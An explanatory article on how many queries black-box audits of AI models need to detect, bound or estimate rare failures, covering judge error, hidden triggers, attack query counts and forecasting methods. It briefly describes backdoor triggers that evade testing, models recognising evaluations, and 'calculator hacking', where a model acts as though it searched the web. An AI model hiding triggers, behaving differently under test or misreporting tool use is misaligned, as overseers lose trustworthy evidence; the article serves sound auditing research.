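# Query budgets and the limits of black-box auditing of AI models

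## What an auditor can ask of a model, and what a query returns

An AI audit is a structured test of whether a model meets stated requirements, usually by someone outside the company that built it. In a black-box audit, the auditor chooses inputs, sends them to the model and reads the outputs, but cannot see how the model computes them. Each input and its output make up one query. The auditor's query budget is the number of queries allowed by money, time, rate limits and the developer's rules. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators of the most capable models often still have only black-box access, and days rather than weeks to use it.

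An auditor who sends 100,000 queries to a model that fails, on average, once in a million queries has only about a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Typical evaluation sets are smaller still, with hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. At a billion queries a day, the same model would fail about a thousand times daily.

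A failure rate such as "once in a million" also has to refer to a stated population of queries. The failure probability p is the chance that a query drawn from that population produces the failure, so p will change with the population. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region.

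### Finding, estimating and bounding

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars in simulation call the search for a single failure "falsification". *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a separate task from estimating how often failures occur. Falsification requires only one failing input, and the auditor may find it by any method, including trying inputs that no ordinary user would type. An auditor who draws queries at random needs about three million for a 95 per cent chance of hitting a one-in-a-million failure. A good search may need far fewer, but it establishes only that the failure exists. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), such searches also tend to converge on one failure, such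 as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored.

An auditor has to observe many failures to estimate p. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study of self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how much driving it would take to estimate the American road-death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A tester would have to observe about 96 deaths, which means about 8.8 billion miles of driving. By the same arithmetic, the one-in-a-million model needs about 96 million queries. With only 100,000, the estimate will usually be zero, and *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that an auditor cannot tell from such a zero whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

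A regulator may not need an estimate of the failure rate, only evidence that it is below some stated limit. For the road-death rate, Kalra and Paddock calculated that this evidence would require 275 million miles without a death, about a thirtieth of the distance needed for an estimate. For a limit of one in a million, the model would have to answer about three million queries without a failure. A run of 100,000 queries without a failure supports only the claim that p is below about three in 100,000, which is thirty times the true rate in the example. Three million is also a best case, because a single failure would mean that more queries were needed.

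Under random sampling, finding a one-in-a-million failure takes three million queries, as does ruling out that rate. An auditor who searches for failures instead may find one after fifty queries. But the search's queries do not come from the distribution to which the failure probability p refers, so finding no failures after three million does not bound p unless the auditor knows how the search skewed the sample and can correct for it. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating p from the start, because a method that does so also finds failures, including the most likely ones.

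### What comes back from one query

At minimum, a query returns whether the model refused or answered. The full text of the response is more useful because a person or program can grade how close it came to a failure. A partial answer hedged with warnings is closer than a flat refusal. Some developers also let auditors read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token. An auditor who can read the probabilities can see how likely each alternative was as well as which token was drawn. The model computes the logits from its activations, the intermediate numbers it produces for a particular input. Its weights, which are fixed after training, determine how one layer's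 activations are turned into the next layer's. A gradient measures how a chosen score would respond to a small change in each part of the input.

The small models in Wu and Hilton's experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and pass 512 activations per token from layer to layer.

| What the auditor gets | Size of the return | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1 bit per query | Black-box |
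| Full text | At most 15.6 bits per output token | Black-box |
| Token probabilities | 48,262 numbers per output token | Grey-box |
| Gradient | 48,262 numbers per input token, one for each possible replacement | White-box |
| Activations | 512 numbers per token at each layer | White-box |
| Weights | The whole model, once | White-box |
| Fine-tuning | An altered model, open to further queries | White-box |
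| Training data, documents, internal results, logs, staff | Nothing per query | Outside-the-box |

A query cannot return more bits than the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, however well an attacker crafts it. For text with 48,262 possible outputs, the limit is about 15.6 bits. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses the same argument to derive the minimum number of queries needed to reconstruct a model's logits without seeing probabilities.

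An auditor who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines, so they are limited by their computing power rather than the developer's rate limit. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that the auditor picks, can bring out abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove. Outside-the-box information helps the auditor decide what to test. Charnock and colleagues' examples include known vulnerabilities, the share of the training data that has both dangerous and legitimate uses, and transcripts of the developer's own attempts to break the model.

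The labels in the right-hand column roughly follow *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which argues for the deeper levels of access. Usage varies. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box and reserve "white-box" for fine-tuning with a training objective the auditor designed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes logits in the black-box access for its lowest level of assurance. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has the logs and system prompts of a deployed product but sees nothing inside the model. An audit report that says only "black-box", "grey-box" or "white-box" therefore leaves unclear what the auditor saw. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Its examples of adequate access include activations,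 gradients, logits and chains of thought, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

The sizes in the table are also upper limits on information of every kind, but an auditor needs information about the failure, and a thousand-word refusal may contain almost none. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, estimated how many bits one query's return carries about whether an attack will succeed, using seven models. When the attacker adapted each query to the previous replies, doubling the bits roughly halved the number of queries needed. Attacks took about a thousand queries with answer text alone, about a hundred with logits added, and a few dozen with the model's full reasoning. Attackers who only reworded the same request repeatedly gained nothing from logits because their method didn't use them. All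 these attacks were limited to 2,000 queries, so the ratios describe failures that are fairly easy to reach and can't safely be applied to a failure that occurs once in a million.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A model can fail rarely for two reasons. The input that sets off the failure may be rare, or the input may be ordinary and the failing output rare, because the model draws its tokens at random and the same question can get a different answer each time. Jones and colleagues call the chance that one fixed input produces the failure its elicitation probability. The failure probability is then an average over inputs:

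p = Σ D(x) · e(x)

where D(x) is the chance of drawing input x and e(x) is its elicitation probability.

One model might fail every time on one input in a million and never on the others, while a second fails one time in a million on every input. Both have p = 10⁻⁶, and an auditor who sends 100,000 randomly drawn inputs once each has a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure from either. Sending the same input again wastes a query on the first model, but is as useful as sending a new one to the second. Token probabilities also help much more with the second model. As Jones and colleagues note, the probability of one specific output can be read off in a single run, so the auditor doesn't need a million draws to detect a one-in-a-million answer. However, a harmful answer can be worded in countless ways, and the calculation covers only one of them. With the first model, probabilities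 help only if inputs close to the bad one already show some raised chance of failure. Wu and Hilton study the pure form of this case, a model that always outputs its top-scoring token, so that all the randomness lies in the input.

Real models show a good deal of the second kind. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful, undisguised requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely response to each request, 1.6 per cent of the requests received a harmful answer. After 10,000 random responses to each request, 74.0 per cent had received at least one harmful answer. The share rose from 1.6 to 63.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent for Olmo-3-7B.

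At this scale, the results depend as much on the judge as on the model. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would mark about 63 per cent of the requests even if every response were harmless. The Olmo figure suggests that the judge in this experiment was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's style of refusal, but it does not show how much of the rise in the other models is real. Some rise is expected, because a single sample seldom lands in the tails of the output distribution. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that alignment training pushes undesirable responses into those tails by making them atypical.

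### What a gradient is, and why it takes the weights

Suppose a severity score depends on two input numbers through the formula 3x₁ − 2x₂. Raising x₁ by one unit raises the score by 3, and raising x₂ by one unit lowers it by 2. The gradient is this list of slopes, (3, −2), and it gives the direction in which the score climbs fastest. Here the slopes are simply the weights in the formula. A neural network stacks many layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear function between them, and the chain rule gives the slope of the whole network as a product of the slopes of its layers. Those slopes depend on the weights and on the activations for the given input. Backpropagation multiplies them together from the last layer to the first, which gives the slope for every input number at once and takes about as much computation as running the model a few times.

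An auditor without access to the weights cannot calculate the gradient directly, but can approximate it by changing one input number at a time by a small amount and measuring how the score changes. This takes three queries for the two-number formula and d + 1 queries for a function of d numbers. Casper and colleagues describe some black-box and grey-box attacks as inefficient estimates of gradients that white-box access would supply directly. The developer can provide those gradients while keeping the weights on its own servers, by letting the auditor request the calculation through an interface and receive only the result. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access.

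Gradients are harder to use on text, because nobody can move a word one per cent of the way towards another word. But the model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the calculation can treat those numbers as if they varied smoothly. Wu and Hilton explain that the gradient's entry for a given position and token approximates how much the score would change if that token were in that position. The approximation holds for small steps, and swapping a token is a large one, so a search has to run the model on the most promising swaps to see which work. The search also needs a graded score. A verdict of "refused" or "answered" stays constant over wide stretches of inputs and then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. The logit of a token that would begin a harmful answer is a more useful target.

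### Locating the failure region and climbing towards it

Suppose an auditor is looking for a near-collision between two aircraft, which Corso and colleagues define as being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Random simulation will almost never produce one. But every simulated flight has a miss distance, and a flight that misses by 2,000 feet is nearer to failure than one that misses by five miles. A search can keep the changes that shrink the distance and build on them. Climbing means using queries to follow a signal like this, which improves on the way to the failure region (the set of inputs on which the system fails).

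Locating is the problem of finding inputs where such a signal exists. Srivastava analyses models that contain a trigger, an input feature that switches on a behaviour the model otherwise never shows, and assumes that the model's outputs match those of a safe model exactly on every input without the trigger. Replies to those inputs therefore give no hint of how close the auditor is to a triggering input. If the triggering inputs are scattered without pattern, each new query has the same chance p of hitting one, whatever the auditor has learned from earlier queries, and n queries succeed with probability at most np. For 100,000 queries and a one-in-a-million trigger, that upper limit is 10 per cent, compared with a 9.5 per cent chance of success for blind sampling. Srivastava constructs the scattering as a worst case for the proof, and many real failures do give some warning on nearby inputs.

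An auditor can use a gradient to find which changes to an input would increase a chosen output. Where the output does not change in any direction, including the directions between real tokens, the gradient is zero, and computing it reveals no more about where the trigger lies than reading the model's text does. The auditor then needs another kind of evidence, such as traces of the trigger in the activations or weights, or a record of the training data.

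## How many random queries a rare failure takes

Suppose an auditor draws n queries independently from the population to which p refers. Each query has a chance of 1 − p of passing without a failure, so the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to η, the chance of missing the failure, and taking logarithms gives n = ln(1/η) / −ln(1 − p). For small p the denominator is almost exactly p, so:

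n ≈ ln(1/η) / p

For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is 2.996, so the auditor needs about 3/p queries. A 99 per cent chance takes 4.6/p queries. With only 1/p queries, the auditor sees one failure on average but has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none.

| Failure probability p | Queries for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Queries to estimate p with 10% relative error | Failures per day at a billion uses |
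|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion | 1 |

A service with a billion uses a day handles three million queries in a little over four minutes. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* argues that this difference in scale is why behaviour nobody saw during development can become prominent after release.

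In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined eight widely used public test sets, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, has a 0.5 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100 queries, a 59 per cent chance of missing one that occurs once in 1,000, and a 99.5 per cent chance of missing one that occurs once in 100,000. A clean result on AdvBench is therefore good evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones.

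### What a clean run rules out

The same formula gives an upper limit on p after n queries without a failure. If p were above 3/n, the auditor would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure, so a clean run rules out such values with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For AdvBench, a clean run limits the failure rate to about one in 174. Drug regulators expect companies to apply the rule to side effects that no trial participant had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a program's failure rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion clean runs.

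The limit depends only on the number of queries, so a model that never fails gets the same 3/n as one that happened not to fail during the test. A model that meets the required standard can also fail the test. Suppose a regulator demands three million clean queries as evidence that p is below one in a million. A model that fails once in two million queries meets that standard but has only a 22 per cent chance of passing, while one that fails once in ten million has a 74 per cent chance.

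A test plan that allows one failure is easier to pass but takes more queries. With one failure in n queries, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so the auditor needs 4.7 million queries to support the same claim. An auditor who checks the results during testing and stops when they look convenient also needs a wider limit, because each extra check is another opportunity to be misled by chance. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses a limit that holds whenever testing stops. This limit increases the number of queries needed by a constant factor, but that number still grows in proportion to 1/p.

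### Estimating p and comparing two models

The number of failures in n queries averages np and typically varies by about √(np), so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). For a relative error of 10 per cent, the auditor needs about 100 failures, and therefore about 100/p queries. The 10 per cent is one standard error, so the 95 per cent margin is about 20 per cent either way. Kalra and Paddock's road-safety calculation similarly requires 96 deaths for a 20 per cent margin. Halving the error takes four times as many queries. Subset simulation, which builds a tiny probability out of larger ones, is an attempt to reduce the number of queries needed.

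Comparing models takes many queries for the same reason. Developers often report that a new model has halved the rate of some harmful behaviour. Kaur calculates that an auditor needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Detecting a halving from one in a million would take about 37 million per model. A small test set with no failures is weak evidence of such a difference. A model that fails once in 1,000 queries is 77 per cent as likely to get through 520 prompts without a failure as a model that fails half as often.

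### Repetitive prompts and unrealistic tests

All these figures assume that the queries are independent. In practice, test writers produce many prompts from a small number of templates and paraphrases, and a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard correction, the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. For a rare failure, ρ is roughly the chance that a second prompt in the family fails if the first one did.

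With families of 25 prompts and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts estimate the failure rate only as precisely as about 290 independent ones. Grouping prompts into families has less effect on the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families, as a more principled treatment. With the same families and a very rare failure, this model raises the number of queries needed from about three million to about six million. If every prompt in a family always gave the same result, three million prompts would be only as informative as 120,000 independent ones.

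Collecting several answers to each prompt causes a similar problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The result supports an estimate of between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent of prompts, but not an estimate of the rate per response, which is what users experience. Repeated sampling of one request, the method that Angell and colleagues used, measures that request's elicitation probability but not how common such requests are. Kaur likewise counts 100 messages from an expert as one trial if the expert chose each in light of the previous reply.

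Test prompts can also be independent of each other but unlike real use. If a model fails on a kind of input that is common in use and almost absent from the test, no number of test queries without a failure limits its real failure rate. A hidden trigger that never appears in the test prompts is an extreme case. To infer a limit on the real failure rate from the test, the auditor has to assume something about how the test differs from use. For example, if no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the real failure rate is at most ten times the test rate, and the limit from the rule of three rises from 3/n to 30/n.

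Kaur measured the mismatch by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the benchmark prompts scored 0.19 with each other and 0.055 with the real queries. However, the real queries came from ordinary chats, while both benchmarks aim to imitate misuse. The benchmarks may be more similar to real attacks, but Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks for comparison.

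### When the judge is wrong

The auditor also needs a judge to decide which responses are failures. Let f be the judge's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless responses that it flags, and let s be its sensitivity, the share of real failures that it catches. The rate of flags is then:

flagged rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)

Suppose the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. If the model fails once in a million queries, a million responses will contain about one real failure and about 1,000 false alarms. The flagged rate would hardly change if the model never failed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that in content moderation, when violations are rare, the relative error in the measured rate is approximately the false-positive rate divided by the true violation rate, which is 1,000 in this example.

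*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns tools for predicting violent crime, calculates how accurate a flag must be. For at least half of the flags to be correct, the judge must be at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to flag a real failure as a harmless response, where p is the failure rate. This ratio is 99 when p is 1 per cent and almost a million when p is one in a million. At the lower rate, even a judge that catches every failure can raise only about one false alarm per million harmless responses.

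If the judge's error rates are known, the auditor can correct for them by subtracting f from the flagged rate and dividing by s − f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, with the error rates estimated from responses that people have labelled. The correction works well for common failures, but in the one-in-a-million example the auditor would be subtracting 0.001 from about 0.001001. To estimate p to within 10 per cent, the auditor would need to know f to within one in ten million, which would take around 100 billion human-labelled harmless responses.

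Having people check the flags is much cheaper. Three million queries would produce about 3,000 false alarms and three real failures, few enough for a small team to read. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* reports that false alarms are usually borderline rather than plainly harmless, so some flags will be hard to settle.

Checking the flags doesn't reveal failures that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge of agents that handle transactions and estimated its sensitivity at about 0.2. With a known sensitivity of 0.2, an auditor would need 15 million clean queries instead of three million to support a limit of one in a million. In one of the study's data sets, the judge flagged nothing, and no statistical correction can recover a failure rate from that. If nobody has measured the judge's sensitivity, a flagged rate of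 zero sets no limit on p. If the judge always misses a particular kind of failure, more queries won't reveal it.

### Calibration error

Some failures involve a model's confidence rather than the content of its answers. A model that is 99 per cent confident but right only 98 per cent of the time has a calibration error of one percentage point. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) asks how many questions with known answers an auditor needs to detect or measure such a gap. If the model's error rate is p and the gap is as large as p, detection becomes possible at about 1/p questions. With many fewer, the auditor will probably see no wrong answers, whether the true error rate is p or 2p.

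Measuring the gap takes more questions than detecting it. Under random sampling, the worst-case measurement error shrinks in proportion to (Lp/n)^(1/3), where n is the number of questions, p is the model's error rate and L limits how quickly the gap can change as the model's confidence changes. Cutting the measurement error to a tenth therefore takes 1,000 times as many questions. For a model with a 1 per cent error rate and a target accuracy of one percentage point, Wang gives 15 questions for detection and 10,000 for measurement. But 15 is only the minimum for any method, and a sample of that size has an 86 per cent chance of containing no wrong answer. Detection starts to become practical at around 100 questions, so measurement takes closer to 100 times as many questions as detection, rather than the roughly 670 times implied by Wang's figures.

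Wang also argues that an auditor who chooses which confidence levels to test can reduce the measurement error to about √(p/n), whatever the value of L. In the same example, this would take about 100 questions instead of 10,000, before constant factors. However, the proof is incomplete. The auditor first works out where the model is overconfident and where it is underconfident. The proof assumes that this will be unclear for only a short stretch of confidence levels, because L limits how steeply the calibration gap can change. But the gap could still stay close to zero across the whole range. Every level could then remain undecided, and the claimed error bound would not follow.

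In an experiment on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the measurement error fell faster with chosen questions than with random ones for all three models tested, and it was below one percentage point after 2,000 questions. But these models had error rates of 16 to 27 per cent, so the result is weak evidence about rare errors. The wider data also need care, because Wang reports a 100 per cent error rate for one of the three models, Llama-4-Maverick, on 701 questions from WinoGrande. Guessing on this two-choice test would get about half right, so the reported rate probably reflects a fault in how the experiment read the model's answers.

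Wang uses a further theorem, titled "White-Box Irrelevance", to claim that access to the model doesn't spare an auditor the work of verification. Somebody does still have to check the model's answers against the world, because the weights don't contain the correct answers to the auditor's questions. But the theorem proves only that an auditor with the weights can't beat √(p/n), the rate Wang claims for well-chosen queries. That rate is better than the rate for random sampling, so the theorem doesn't rule out that white-box access could save queries. Wang also allows an exception to the claim where access to the model shows that the calibration gap follows a curve with only a few unknown parameters.

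Neither claim applies to every kind of failure. To choose questions by confidence, the auditor must see the model's confidence, which in Wang's experiments came from token probabilities and so required grey-box access. This method also doesn't help find harmful answers that are unrelated to confidence. The argument about weights holds only when the correct answers are facts outside the model. But whether a model will write instructions for a weapon depends on its weights and the input, and a judge with the right expertise can recognise the failure by reading the output.

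### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Testing on real conversations removes much of the mismatch between test and use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. An AI grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about the use of tools. After the new model's release, the researchers run the same grader on its real conversations and compare the rates of misbehaviour with those from the test. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 from GPT-5.4.

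The main comparison in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) is between the simulation and the company's existing test, which uses prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the existing test did so in seven. The simulation's predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.2 classified simulated and real conversations as tests at similar rates, 5.1 and 5.4 per cent, but it classified almost all conversations from traditional evaluations as tests.

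For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay at its previous rate, partly because many of the rates barely changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the live system, which they may be able to fix, rather than to changes in what users asked. The forecasts also predict what the graders will flag, so if a grader misses the same failures before and after release, a forecast would look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates were both too low.

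The size of the sample limits how rare a behaviour the method can measure, and OpenAI states that it can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The researchers drew about 200,000 conversations from each of the three earlier models. For a behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 messages, a sample of that size would contain one case on average and none 37 per cent of the time. Even the rarest category that the graders tracked in GPT-5.4, which covered remarks in the model's reasoning that concern being tested, occurred about once in 45,000 replies.

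Misbehaviour has to be more common to be detected reliably if nobody has thought to look for it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. They calculated that each kind would have to occur in at least about one in 35,000 conversations for the audit to have 95 per cent confidence of catching all of up to ten new kinds. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has only about an even chance of appearing at all in 700,000.

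Outside auditors usually have no access to recent user conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own data. With WildChat, the researchers also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. These predictions are useful for common misbehaviour, but 100,000 conversations would be too few to estimate the rates of rarer failures reliably, even if WildChat matched current use perfectly. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting the estimate for that bias.

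## Black-box methods that need fewer queries

Random sampling needs many queries because it uses only whether the model failed on each one. An auditor who also measures how close each response came to failure, or who assumes that similar inputs give similar results, may be able to estimate p with far fewer than 100/p queries. Both the number of queries saved and the accuracy of the estimate depend on assumptions about how failures are arranged, which the auditor can check only where failures are common.

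### Extrapolating from the most effective prompts

If an auditor sends every prompt once, a prompt that the model always refuses looks the same as one that it answers once in 10,000 tries. The two prompts differ in their elicitation probability, the chance that the model answers. Jones and colleagues use this probability to forecast how a model will behave on far more prompts than anyone has tested. A larger set of prompts is more likely to include an unusually effective one, so the highest elicitation probability tends to rise with the size of the set. If it rises in a regular way, an auditor can measure the rise in a small test and extrapolate to larger sets.

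The method converts each elicitation probability e into a score, which is higher when e is higher:

ψ = −ln(−ln e)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, shows that the highest values of many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called a Gumbel tail. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then in a Gumbel tail the logarithm of S(ψ) falls along a straight line once ψ is high enough:

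ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative. Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds, so that S(Q(n)) is 1/n. Then:

ln(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The auditor fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and uses the fit to estimate Q(n) for a much larger n. If one tested prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in prompts. The fitted straight line continues this pattern, so the exponent falls to about 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The best of 100,000 prompts should therefore elicit a failure about 1.7 per cent of the time, even though the auditor would probably have seen none after sending each test prompt once.

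The paper prints the last step of the derivation with −b instead of +b. In this example, the printed formula gives a forecast of 99.6 per cent instead of 1.7 per cent. The published forecasts are much too accurate for the researchers to have used this formula, so the error is probably only in the text.

The main experiments covered 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each question, and the researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For four Anthropic models, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts instead of a line to the top ten, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. Underestimates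 are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The baseline was too low in 72 per cent of cases, and the Gumbel method in 34 per cent.

The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test prompts to a factor of about 22 with 1,000. Jones and colleagues also report that 72 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. An auditor who makes a single forecast cannot tell which group it belongs to.

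The method did better at forecasting what share of prompts would be highly effective. The researchers set a threshold, such as an elicitation probability of 50 per cent, and predicted how many prompts would reach it as a share of the total, using tests in which none had. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about six, compared with about 4,500 for the baseline.

Most of these experiments needed grey-box access. The researchers used token probabilities to calculate the chance of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, which takes a single run per prompt. An auditor who sees only text has to send each prompt many times and count the failures. Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 100 or 500 responses per prompt, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 10,000 prompts. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on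 average, compared with about three for reusing the highest value from the test. But this was an easier task, because elicitation probabilities below about 1 per cent can't be measured reliably with 100 responses, which left a much narrower range to forecast.

Repeated sampling also removes much of the saving. Testing 1,000 prompts 100 times each takes 100,000 queries, ten times as many as sending all 10,000 prompts once. That is still a tenth of the million queries needed to test every prompt 100 times, so it makes sense for measuring how effective the best of the 10,000 prompts is, but not for finding out whether any of them would cause a failure if users sent each one once. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to reach the top ten. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* proposes measuring a few prompts with more efficient sampling methods and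 then extrapolating from those.

The researchers tested forecasts that extrapolated by up to about three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating by six. They expect the trend to hold that far but could not check. The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same population as the test prompts, whereas real attackers change their prompts in response to what works.

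### Subset simulation

Extrapolation projects a trend into a region that the auditor hasn't sampled. With subset simulation, the auditor instead moves queries into that region step by step and records how unlikely each step was. Engineers have used this method for more than two decades to estimate how often structures fail.

The auditor needs a severity score and a population of inputs. Suppose the true failure probability is 10⁻⁵. The auditor queries the model with 20,000 random inputs and sets the first threshold at the score that the worst 10 per cent exceed. A random input has a one-in-ten chance of passing this threshold. The auditor keeps the 2,000 inputs above it and uses them to generate 18,000 more that are also above it. The worst 10 per cent of this new set give a second threshold, which a random input has a one-in-100 chance of passing. The auditor repeats this until the threshold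 reaches the level that counts as failure.

| Set of inputs | New queries | Share that passes the next threshold | Chance for a random input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 20,000 | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| Above threshold 1 | 18,000 | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| Above threshold 2 | 18,000 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Above threshold 3 | 18,000 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Above threshold 4 | 18,000 | 10% (these are failures) | 1 in 100,000 |

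Subset simulation needs 92,000 queries in total. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example and gives a figure of about 100,000 queries, compared with 10 million for plain sampling with a 10 per cent error. For a failure ten times rarer, subset simulation needs another 18,000 queries, while plain sampling needs 100 million in total.

The shares in the table multiply to give p only if the new inputs keep their relative probabilities from the original population, so the auditor cannot simply invent inputs similar to the bad ones. Instead, the auditor starts a chain from each retained input. At each step, the auditor makes a small random change to the input and decides whether to keep the change by a rule that favours inputs that are more common in the population. The auditor then queries the model and rejects the change if the score has fallen below the threshold, in which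 case the old input counts again. Over many steps, the chain visits inputs above the threshold in proportion to how common they are in the population.

If the inputs within each set were independent, the estimate in this example would have a relative error of about 5 per cent. Successive inputs in a chain resemble each other, so the real error is larger. It can be much larger if the inputs that lead to failure are in a part of the population with unremarkable early scores, because the auditor will have discarded inputs from that part at the first threshold.

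### RARETRAP and its prompt distribution

Subset simulation is hard to apply to language models. Many failures have no obvious severity score, and nobody can write down the probability distribution of users' prompts or make small random changes to prompts that preserve it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second problem by inventing a population of prompts. Its method, RARETRAP, draws 200 random numbers, uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points in the space where a small language model represents its tokens, and replaces each point with the nearest token. Small changes to the numbers produce related prompts, and the numbers have known probabilities, so subset simulation can work on them directly. The method only needs to send prompts to the audited model and read the text it returns.

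The researchers studied two failures that are easy to score: responses of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste computing power, and extreme repetition. For one model, OLMo-3-7B, the median response length was 69 tokens in the random set, 651 in the next set and 4,159 in the set after that. Response length works well as a severity score because a response of about a thousand tokens is already unusual, and one that fails to stop tends to continue until it reaches the limit.

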